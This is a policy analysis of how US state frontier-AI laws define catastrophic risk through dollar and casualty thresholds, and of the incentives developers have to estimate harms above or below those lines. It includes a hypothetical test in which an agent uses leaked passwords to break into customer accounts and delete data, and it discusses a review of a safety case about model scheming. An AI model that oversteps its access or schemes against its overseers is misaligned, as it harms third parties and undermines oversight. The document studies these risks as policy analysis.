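Duties that grew in proportion to the chance of crossing the figure would remove the cliff, but under the statutes a developer either has to cover a risk in its framework or does not. The statutes require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and set no minimum probability, so someone has to choose one, and the cliff reappears at that probability. If a developer treats a 10% chance as material, it must cover a risk with a 10.1% chance of exceeding $1 billion and may omit one with a 9.9% chance.

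The choice of probability also changes how the dollar figure works in practice. The table gives the median loss at which a risk would qualify, assuming the attack is certain to happen.

| Minimum probability that counts as material | Median loss needed, wide spread (σ = 1) | Median loss needed, narrow spread (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $280 million | $880 million |
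| 1% | $98 million | $790 million |
| 0.1% | $46 million | $730 million |

When the spread is wide, lowering the minimum probability from 50% to 1% has about the same effect as cutting the statutory figure to a tenth. By comparison, legislators only doubled the dollar figure between SB 1047 and the current laws. The definition also sets no time period, and a 1% chance each year amounts to nearly 10% over a decade.

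Other bills used different words. New York's original RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk". "Probable" might mean more likely than not, while "non-trivial" suggests a much lower chance. "Material" is perhaps somewhere between them.

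In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is "material" to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court read "material" in the AI statutes the same way, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 5 million people could be material even if the same chance of killing 51 was not. That would be sensible, but the AI statutes contain no instruction to apply this test.

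Developers could fill the gap in their own frameworks, where they must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but so far they have mostly not used numbers to do so. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but attaches no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gave it 10% on the criterion for quantified risk tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons work, which identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

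### How an unknown line affects care

A developer that does not know where the legal line is might take extra care to stay clear of it, or might take less care because it could cross the line and escape liability. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that either can happen. In their model, a firm chooses a level of risk *x*, which brings it a benefit *B*(*x*) and causes harm *L*(*x*) to other people. A court later decides how much risk was permissible. If the firm took more risk than that, which happens with probability *F*(*x*), it pays for the whole harm. The firm therefore tries to maximize *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

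Let *x*\* be the level of risk that is best for society. The firm's gain from taking slightly more risk than this is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*),

where the prime marks the rate of change as risk increases. The first term is the part of the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, and it encourages too little care. The second reflects the greater chance of having to pay at all, and it encourages too much. Which term is larger depends on the case, even if courts err equally often in both directions. Calfee and Craswell note that the marginal effect on liability is the same if the legal line is certain but depends on an outcome that the firm only partly controls. A developer whose safeguards reduce the likely damage without determining it is in that position.

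The state AI laws do not make developers pay for the harm, so the relevant version of the model has a fixed cost *K* for crossing the line. For a developer that makes honest disclosures and follows its own framework, *K* is mostly scrutiny, since the penalties are for failing to do those things. Suppose *K* is equivalent to $10 million. If the attack happens, safeguards that lower the median loss from $1.1 billion to $900 million save the developer an expected $6.8 million under the narrow spread, but only $0.8 million under the wide spread. Far below the line, however, safeguards save more under the wide spread. Lowering the median from $500 million to $300 million saves $1.3 million, compared with almost nothing under the narrow spread.

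Uncertainty thus weakens the incentive near the threshold and extends it to smaller harms. These savings are tiny compared with the harm itself, so ordinary tort liability probably does more to encourage care than the state thresholds do. But a federal order that stopped a company's main product could raise *K* to billions of dollars, and in this model a large enough fixed cost leads to too much caution.

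Later theoretical work suggests that developers might welcome a stated probability. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm facing a vaguer rule may slightly raise or lower its effort, but this helps it only a little, and the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval hurts it much more. They think this helps explain why large companies sometimes accept a less favorable rule if it is clear.

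### Risks that the threshold puts in the wrong order

Stating a probability would make the test clearer, but the test would still measure only the chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose an unsupervised model is almost certain to attack an isolated chemical plant and seriously injure all 49 people there. Another model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that injures 51 people and harms no one else. The first risk has an expected toll of about 49 casualties, almost a thousand times the second's 0.051. Yet the first cannot qualify as a catastrophic risk at any probability, while the second can if a court considers 1 in 1,000 material.

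The example depends on a hard limit of 49 people. If 49 were the median of a forecast, even the narrow spread would give a chance of around 40% that more than 50 people would be hurt, and the risk would very likely count. Uncertainty therefore brings many cases close to the threshold under the statute, but it has much less effect on smaller harms that are nearly certain. An attack sure to injure 20 people still has about 400 times the expected toll of the 1-in-1,000 risk, and no plausible spread around a well-founded estimate of 20 would bring it under the statute.

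The threshold also ignores how far above the line a harm might go. Consider two attacks that each have a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage:

| | Attack A (σ = 0.5) | Attack B (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $527 million | $77 million |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Loss exceeded in 1 case out of 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $37 billion |

Attack B is usually much less damaging than Attack A, but its worst outcomes are about 15 times larger. A test based only on the chance of exceeding $1 billion treats the two as equal.

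### Expected harm as the measure

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. It ranks the chemical plant far above the 1-in-1,000 risk and has no cliff at 51 people or $1 billion. Safety-critical industries already judge risk by severity and likelihood together, while AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

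Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate expected harm for AI misuse, because companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders cannot compare them. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this once without AI and once with it, then add up the differences across attack types.

For cyberattacks, they divided the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack. They then estimated how much a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add to the baseline. Four of the ten types show how the calculation works.

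| Type of attack | Attempts a year that AI adds | Success rate of those attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
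| All ten types | | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% in the second row comes from a test result used as an indicator of real-world capability. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

The result depends heavily on who can use the model. The researchers assume that publishing its weights would double the added harm, to $135.8 billion, and that restricting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.32 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

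Anterola and colleagues use the statutory $1 billion only as a rough reference, and they warn that their yearly totals cannot be compared with a figure for a single incident. For example, the $19.2 billion in the phishing row is the total for 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each, all far below the threshold.

Only two of the ten types, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, cause more than $1 billion in harm per success on average. On the paper's numbers, AI adds about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one in roughly 380 years. It is unclear under the statutes whether that chance is material. Attacks through suppliers could raise the chance, since AI adds about one successful supplier attack every three years, with an average harm of $500 million. If one in ten of these exceeded $1 billion, the yearly chance of a harm above the threshold would be nearly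 4%. Whether the chance is material therefore depends on how widely harms vary around the average, which the paper does not estimate. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from incidents below the threshold.

### Objections to expected harm

The estimates are fragile, as the researchers admit. They chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrations, and the total is proportional to the baseline. Across the baseline's confidence interval, the added harm rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the exposure target falls from about 7% to 0.7%. The model's success rate against large companies is 60% in the simulation, but only 8.4% when calculated by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack. The baseline also assumes about seven successful attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more each on average, which seems far more than the public record supports.

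Despite this uncertainty, the estimated harm from public access stays well above $1 billion at both ends of the interval. It also stays well above $1 billion if AI defenses prevent three-quarters of the harm from the simpler attacks. But the total is too coarse to distinguish one model from another, because it would still be about $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack.

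Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues do not make expected harm the trigger for safeguards. Their lowest trigger is any full completion of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, and they say it would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. They wanted a yes-or-no test because a precise success rate would be harder to defend. To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval to be above zero. But under their statistical method, a single success in ten attempts meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, so luck could easily decide which side of this new cliff it is on.

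Even a careful analyst has trouble with tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8 deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance has an expected toll of 8,000. No test of a model can distinguish between these two probabilities, yet the choice between them could outweigh everything else in the assessment. Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid this problem but require another cutoff.

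Expected harm can also hide the extremes. Attack A has an expected loss of about $600 million and a worst 1-in-1,000 loss of $2.5 billion. Attack B has a slightly lower expected loss, about $570 million, but a worst 1-in-1,000 loss of $37 billion. A government that worries most about losses too large to recover from would want to know about that difference.

Finally, expected harm is hard to prove. Investigators can count casualties, but they can learn very little from one attack about whether its probability had been 2% or 4%. Estimates for cybercrime can at least be checked against a long record. Anterola and colleagues found no such record for biological weapons and declined to give a number, because the frequency of sophisticated attacks, their success rate and their toll cannot be observed. Any estimate would rest on expert judgment about events that have never happened.

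This objection supports a fixed figure for counted harm, but it is a much weaker defense of the current rules on forecasts, because a developer already needs a probability to decide whether a risk above the figure is material. A poor estimate is also difficult to challenge under the statutes, because all three states exempt statements about catastrophic risk from the ban on misleading claims if they were reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator might disprove an absurd estimate, but when several estimates are reasonable, the developer can choose among them.

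## Incentives to describe a harm as above or below the figure

When reasonable estimates of a harm fall on both sides of the threshold, a developer has a motive to prefer one side. The argument that this framing incentive matters has four premises. The developer estimates the size of a possible harm before anyone else does. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves room for judgment, so the same facts can support an estimate above or below the figure. One of those estimates is less burdensome for the developer. If the developer wrongly chooses that estimate, officials will struggle to prove the error. If all four premises are true, estimates should drift toward the less burdensome side, even at companies where nobody lies.

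### How well the statutes fit the argument

The developer makes the first assessment. In California it writes its own framework, chooses its own capability thresholds, runs the assessments and summarizes the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and no state official has to produce a rival estimate. The developer is less likely to be first when the harm has already happened, because members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state, and the victims of a large attack will probably start counting their losses before the developer does.

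Under the three state laws, a developer must disclose a risk above the figure and describe its mitigations, but it chooses those mitigations itself. It must carry them out once they are in its framework, and the disclosure may bring bad publicity. A company that already has good safeguards might therefore lose very little by putting a risk above the figure. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge could block a model, so a company that did the same could lose its main product. The incentive to describe the risk as below the figure would therefore be much stronger.

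Errors in a forecast are hard to prove, partly because few people see the forecast. Under the Act, as archived by AGORA, developers send summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

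### One cyberattack described two ways

Whether a harm can be described as above or below the figure depends mostly on how much room the definition leaves for interpretation. Suppose a large developer tests a new model as an agent that maintains computer systems. In 2 of 200 test runs, the agent, unsupervised and told to cut storage costs at a simulated hosting company, uses leaked passwords to enter other customers' accounts and deletes their data.

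The developer's staff work out what this would mean in real use. A first wave of deletions would hit 1,500 businesses before the hosting company reset its passwords. If the reset failed, a second wave three weeks later would hit 1,000 more. Each business would spend $600,000 restoring its data and lose $500,000 in sales. The developer then has to decide whether this is a catastrophic risk.

| Point of judgment | Description that favors "below" | Description that favors "above" |
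|---|---|---|
| Scenario | First wave only, because the reset would probably work | Both waves, because one failed reset is enough |
| Foreseeability | An oddity of an artificial test, seen in 1% of runs | Behavior that the developer's own staff have seen twice |
| The model's contribution | Leaked passwords and weak security did the damage | The model chose to use the passwords and delete the data |
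| Public availability | Anyone can read about the technique in security guides | The model acted on the technique and did not merely describe it |
| Number of incidents | Two attacks, three weeks apart | One attack in two waves |
| Property damage | The cost of restoring data | The cost of restoring data, plus lost sales |

Three of these choices determine the total:

| | Restoring data only | Restoring data and lost sales |
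|---|---|---|
| First wave only | $900 million | $1.65 billion |
| Both waves, as one incident | $1.5 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Both waves, as two incidents | $900 million and $600 million | $1.65 billion and $1.1 billion |

If lost sales count, the risk exceeds $1 billion however the developer answers the other two questions. If they don't, it exceeds $1 billion only when the developer both includes the second wave and treats the two waves as one incident. The text gives some support for leaving lost sales out. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, counted damage to "rights in money or property", and the enacted version dropped "money". But the Act also covers intangible property, which might include a right to payment under a contract.

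The number of incidents is just as open to interpretation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not come from a "single incident", so the risk might not meet the threshold.

The other arguments for "below" are less convincing. The exclusion for public information covers information that a model outputs, whereas here the danger comes from what the agent does. The exclusion would matter more if a person had asked the model for instructions, but if that person then directed the attack, the case might fall outside the cyberattack clause anyway. A developer would also find it difficult to call behavior unforeseeable after seeing it in a test. This gives developers some reason to test less, although "foreseeable"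 presumably covers what a competent developer could have predicted, not only what this one noticed.

The developer would have to show that the model's contribution was not even material, which is hard when the model did the deleting. The New York State Senate's text still allows a dispute about this after the event, since nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

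The structure of the definition also favors the conclusion that a risk falls below the threshold. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets every element, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold needs to successfully dispute only one. If a court had an independent 80% chance of accepting each of five elements (foreseeability, contribution, lack of supervision, a single incident and size), the chance that it would accept all five would be only about 33%.

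### Honest disagreement and misstatement

Two careful, honest analysts could fill in these tables differently. The California Act allows for this, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that are both reasonable and made in good faith.

An analyst who expects the password reset to work and writes down $900 million is therefore safe. A developer is not safe if its staff have concluded that the two waves are one incident costing $1.5 billion and it then publishes a statement that it foresees no attack above $1 billion. An outsider might reasonably have reached the lower estimate, but the developer did not believe it.

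An intermediate case is a company that works out which reading of "single incident" keeps the risk below the line and then adopts it. Its managers may sincerely believe that reading is correct by the time they publish. The framing incentive probably has most of its effect in cases like this, and the ban does little to prevent them. The best evidence of bad faith would be inconsistency, for instance if the company counted lost sales when it bought insurance but left them out of its risk assessment.

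A developer can also avoid making a false statement by making a vague one, since nobody can disprove a dollar estimate that was never written down. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought the ban on false statements was still worth having, provided that the Act also makes developers give sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk, which it probably does. Another replied that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject. How much detail the state will demand is still uncertain.

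### What a false estimate would cost

Suppose a developer does consider making a deliberate misstatement, and cares only about money and statutory penalties. It gains from the misstatement if

*C* > *p* × *F*,

where *C* is the cost it avoids by staying below the line, *p* is the chance that the state detects and proves the misstatement, and *F* is the penalty.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Once all three laws apply, one false statement to a national audience might violate each of them. The penalties would then total at most $3 million the first time and $7 million each later time. The false statement stops being profitable when the chance of proving it reaches *C* divided by *F*.

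| Cost avoided | California alone ($1 million) | Three states, first violation ($3 million) | Three states, later violation ($7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 3% | 1.4% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| $2 million | No chance is high enough | 67% | 29% |

Even a small chance of proof is enough to deter a developer from misstating a harm if staying below the line saves only some staff time, but the penalties are too low if the developer would avoid paying for an expensive safeguard. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". California could perhaps raise the total by treating each repetition as a separate violation. A false estimate that appeared in a transparency report and four quarterly summaries would then cost up to $5 million.

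The California committee records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during the summer of 2025, when they also added the good-faith exception to the bill. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. If a violation had a 10% chance of being proved, the expected penalty under California's original maximum would have been $1 million instead of $100,000.

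The inequality leaves out most of the losses a company would worry about. If the attack later happened, the victims' lawyers could use the hidden estimate as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Customers and employees might leave. Suppose these losses came to $100 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of the misstatement would be $10.1 million, and the statutory penalty would account for only about 1% of it. The chance of exposure would also rise after a disaster, because investigators would search the company's files much more thoroughly.

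*C* can also be negative. A developer may gain from describing its model as dangerous, because the description makes the model sound powerful or the company sound responsible. So although the inequality shows that the fines alone are a weak deterrent in expensive cases, it doesn't show that developers will misstate their risks.

### A liability shield rewards high estimates

So far, crossing the threshold has brought duties, so developers have had reason to prefer the lower estimate. They would want the higher one if crossing it brought a benefit, as it would have under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444. This February 2026 bill would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in property.

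To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. It could skip the two publications if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

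Suppose a developer is negligent but not reckless, and each victim would win $5 million. If 99 people are seriously injured, the developer owes $495 million. If one more person is seriously injured and the developer meets the conditions, it owes nothing.

In the hosting example, the developer would now want to include the second wave and the lost sales. It would also stress the model's role, because the shield covered only harms "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. The bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so on a literal reading a developer could combine separate events. Forty unsupervised crimes that each seriously injured three people would total 120 casualties, which is enough for the shield, although no single crime would come close to the threshold.

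This incentive has limits. The shield would have applied to harm that had already happened, and a company cannot easily exaggerate a count of the dead and injured in court. Property damage is easier to exaggerate. A developer that emphasized its model's role would also be taking a risk, because it would have helped to prove the case against itself if the court found that the developer had not followed its protocol.

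In April, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Two law professors Munis interviewed also criticized the bill. Anat Lior said the law does not usually require intent or recklessness to hold a company liable for a highly dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

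In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Transformer report that quotes her explanation. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national standards, and that people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. Her explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the April statement, since the safe harbor was the bill's main provision and the transparency rules were conditions for receiving it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which became the Illinois disclosure law.

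SB 3444 did not pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record, lists three extensions of the bill's committee deadline but no committee vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where bills wait for a hearing, and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in mid-July. The Senate had passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House followed by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Senator Bill Cunningham, who had introduced SB 3444, also co-sponsored SB 315.

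### Strict liability rewards low estimates again

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed nearly the opposite of SB 3444. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

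Ordinary negligence law would still apply below the line, so the developer could still be liable there. If victims with losses just under $1 billion had a 40% chance of proving negligence, the developer would expect to pay about $400 million. Just above the line, it would pay the full $1 billion if the victims could show that its model had caused the harm. The developer would therefore again want the losses counted as less than $1 billion.

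The institute's wording limits some of the arguments in the hosting example. It measures harm per event or over any 12-month period, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by calling the two waves separate incidents. The developer also could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own. But the infrastructure test adds the word "significant", which requires judgment, and the wording leaves open whether lost sales are property damage.

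| Rule | Consequence of passing the figure | Estimate that favors the developer |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Duties to assess, disclose and report | Low |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A judge may block the model | Low |
| SB 3444 | Freedom from liability | High |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Liability without proof of fault | Low |

In a lawsuit, the victims' incentive is the opposite of the developer's. They would have argued for the lower total under SB 3444 and would argue for the higher one under strict liability. Each side could demand the other's documents, and a court would decide. Under the disclosure laws, no opposing party challenges the developer when it makes its forecast, so the framing incentive may do more damage there even though less money is at stake.

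### How developers define severe harm

If developers can describe harm as they like, signs of this should appear in their safety documents. Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is one detailed example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

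In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper had described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers replied that without agreement in society, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

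The missing definition affected the substance of the review. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that a model would therefore need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

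The second example is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, yet they present it as a clear case of severe harm. They had no commercial reason to stretch the term, which suggests that people apply such definitions loosely even without a framing incentive. Even the CrowdStrike outage might not reach the California figure, because much of an outage's cost is lost business rather than damaged property.

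The case is not evidence that DeepMind was avoiding a statutory line. The company published it in 2025, before California's Act took effect, and the reviewers could not tell whether it played any part in the decision to release the model. They also credited DeepMind with being unusually open about its argument, and this openness allowed them to criticize it.

Vague severity terms are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

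OpenAI's definition, by contrast, has numbers, but they are far above the statutory ones. Thousands of deaths or grave injuries is at least 40 times the statutory casualty figure, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is at least 200 times the dollar figure. An attack that killed 500 people and did $5 billion of damage would far exceed California's thresholds but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. A company that used only such a definition to decide which risks to assess could leave out many that the Act covers. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a capability that could kill thousands could usually kill 60, and safeguards against the larger harm would often prevent the smaller one.

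LawAI's analysis, the law firms' summaries and the DeepMind review report no proven case of a developer deliberately understating a harm under these laws. California's Act has applied only since January 2026, so there has been little time for a case to emerge. In that month, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Internal risk summaries are also confidential, so outsiders might not notice an understatement. The framing incentive is a well-supported argument about motives, but nobody has yet measured its effect on what developers disclose.

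### Whistleblowers

The people most likely to notice an understatement work for the developer. According to LawAI, the law protects any employee in California, not only risk staff, who reports a violation of the Act to the authorities, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. An engineer who had seen the $1.5 billion estimate could therefore take it to the Attorney General if the company published a lower estimate that it did not believe.

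The protection is weaker when the company has a defensible reading. If it sincerely treats the two waves as separate incidents, it has not violated the Act. The engineer would then have to rely on the narrower protection for risk staff who warn of a danger to public health or safety, and an attack that only deletes data may not pose such a danger.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the threshold "difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous" and warns that companies interpret such phrases narrowly. "Difficult to prove" goes slightly too far, since an employee needs reasonable cause for a belief and does not have to prove that the harm would pass the figure. LawAI considers that standard favorable to whistleblowers but shares the concern that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate the harm.

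The Act does not protect contractors. The California committee lists their removal from the bill among the summer's amendments, and LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. In the hosting example, the person who watched the agent delete the data might well be a contractor.

The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

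### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois has added a check that does not depend on an employee coming forward. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

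The audit covers compliance with the Act's framework requirements, including any material deviations and the quality of internal controls. This raises *p* in the inequality and should make crude understatement riskier. If the developer's framework requires staff to assess the worst plausible scenario, and their file contains a $1.5 billion estimate that the published summary omits, a competent auditor ought to find the discrepancy.

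They are less useful against a framework that builds in the favorable reading. If the document tells staff to assess the most likely scenario, count only the cost of restoring data and treat each wave as a separate incident, staff will arrive at $900 million every time. An auditor who checks whether they followed the framework could then report full compliance. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. To question the estimate, the auditor would have to decide that the framework's way of counting harm does not satisfy the Act, but the Act has no rules for counting harm.

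## Evidence from other laws on behaviour near a numeric line

The AI statutes are too new to show how developers estimate harms close to the statutes' thresholds. Many older laws also attach duties to a number, and some have produced decades of records on contracts, accidents, mergers and company payrolls. Economists and lawyers have used these records to test whether people who gain from being on one side of a line end up there more often than expected. They mostly do, but the evidence is better for contracts and mergers than for forecasts of harm, which the AI statutes mainly rely on.

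### How a bunching study works

Researchers usually look for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on the favorable side of a line. Suppose a law requires open competition for public contracts worth more than $10 million. A researcher sorts several thousand contracts by value into $500,000 bands and counts how many fall in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands next to the line, and use the curve to estimate how many contracts those bands would hold if the line had no effect.

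Say the curve predicts 100 contracts in the band just below $10 million and 96 in the band just above, but the real counts are 140 and 60. The excess below the line is

(140 − 100) / 100 = 40%.

The band above the line is short by 36 contracts, close to the 40 extra below it, as we would expect if officials moved contracts across the line. If nothing were missing above, the cluster would probably have another cause, such as a preference for round numbers or a second law that uses the same figure. The best check is a change in the law. If the line moves to $12 million and the cluster follows, a preference for round numbers cannot explain it.

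The results of a bunching study also depend on the choice of curve. In *Evidence on the deleterious impact of sustained use of polynomial regression*, Gelman and Zelizer showed that very flexible curves can follow random noise and produce a false jump at a line. They were criticizing regression discontinuity, a related method that compares outcomes on the two sides of a line, but a bunching study with an overly flexible curve runs a similar risk.

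Researchers also can't tell from a cluster how people got below the line. An official might build a smaller bridge, split one bridge into two contracts, or record a lower value for the same bridge. The difference matters for AI because a developer that adds safeguards until the worst foreseeable attack would cost $900 million has reduced the danger, whereas one that stops counting lost sales has only changed the estimate. Bunching studies also miss people who respond by not reporting a case at all, because that case never enters the data.

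### Forecasts of what a federal rule will cost

American agencies make a forecast much like the one AI developers make. Since 1981, presidents have required a full cost-benefit analysis for any rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. The agency sends the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. The process takes time and money, and OIRA may demand changes. The agency therefore has a reason to prefer an estimate of $95 million to one of $105 million, and it makes the first estimate itself.

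Donald Arbuckle, a former acting head of OIRA, recalled that agencies sometimes tried to keep a rule under the $100 million threshold by dividing it into smaller ones or arguing that its costs were lower. He thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was especially good at this and often took the low end of a range of possible costs. His account appears in *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review* that also tried to measure the practice.

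The study covered the economically significant rules that OIRA reviewed for three agencies between 2000 and October 2010, and checked how each agency had classified them when they first appeared in the government's published agenda. OIRA later moved 16 of the EPA's 78 rules above the line, 3 of 10 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and 4 of 22 at the Department of the Interior. The four Interior rules concerned contentious subjects such as oil royalties and abandoned mines. None of the department's routine rules on hunting migratory birds changed class.

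Only five EPA rules moved the other way. If honest mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a split as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about once in 75 tries. But the comparison is unfair because the author drew the sample from rules that had reached OIRA as economically significant. The sample therefore omits any rule that the EPA first put above the line and then dropped below it before any review.

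Mendelson and Wiener (2014) raised a more basic objection, that agencies put rules on the agenda long before they know what the rules will contain. The test of avoidance would be the agency's estimate when it sent the rule to OIRA, which the note did not examine. The note also counted rules whose significance the agency had first listed as undetermined, even though the agency had not yet made an estimate that could be too low.

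Estimated costs can also rise for innocent reasons as a rule develops. The Cato Institute compared the proposed and final versions of 160 rules from 2012 and 2013 and found an average increase in estimated cost of $137.1 million, although a few rules may account for much of it. Changes of that size would push some rules across the $100 million line whatever the agency's motives.

Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA from 1993 to 1998, attributed most of the disputes she saw to miscalculation. She also remembered that when her office checked outstanding rules in 1993, few were close to $100 million. Most were either well below it or in the hundreds of millions. If that is right, most agencies had little to gain from lowering an estimate by a few percent, and those that did avoid review would have had to understate it by much more.

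Mendelson and Wiener report that Alex Acs and Charles Cameron studied 25 federal agencies and found no sign that they split large rules into smaller ones when OIRA reviewed more of their work. The number of smaller rules rose, which is consistent with splitting, but splitting should also have reduced the number of large rules, and that number did not fall. Acs and Cameron called their measure coarse, and it could not detect an agency that avoided review only for the few rules it expected OIRA to dislike.

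In 1988, the Department of Health and Human Services used a different tactic while writing a rule that required clinics to keep abortion services separate from federally funded programs. Commenters argued that the rule's cost required a full analysis. According to *OIRA Avoidance*, the department replaced its fixed requirement with a case-by-case test of several factors, then said the costs were too speculative to require review. An AI developer's risk summary that gives no dollar estimate would work the same way.

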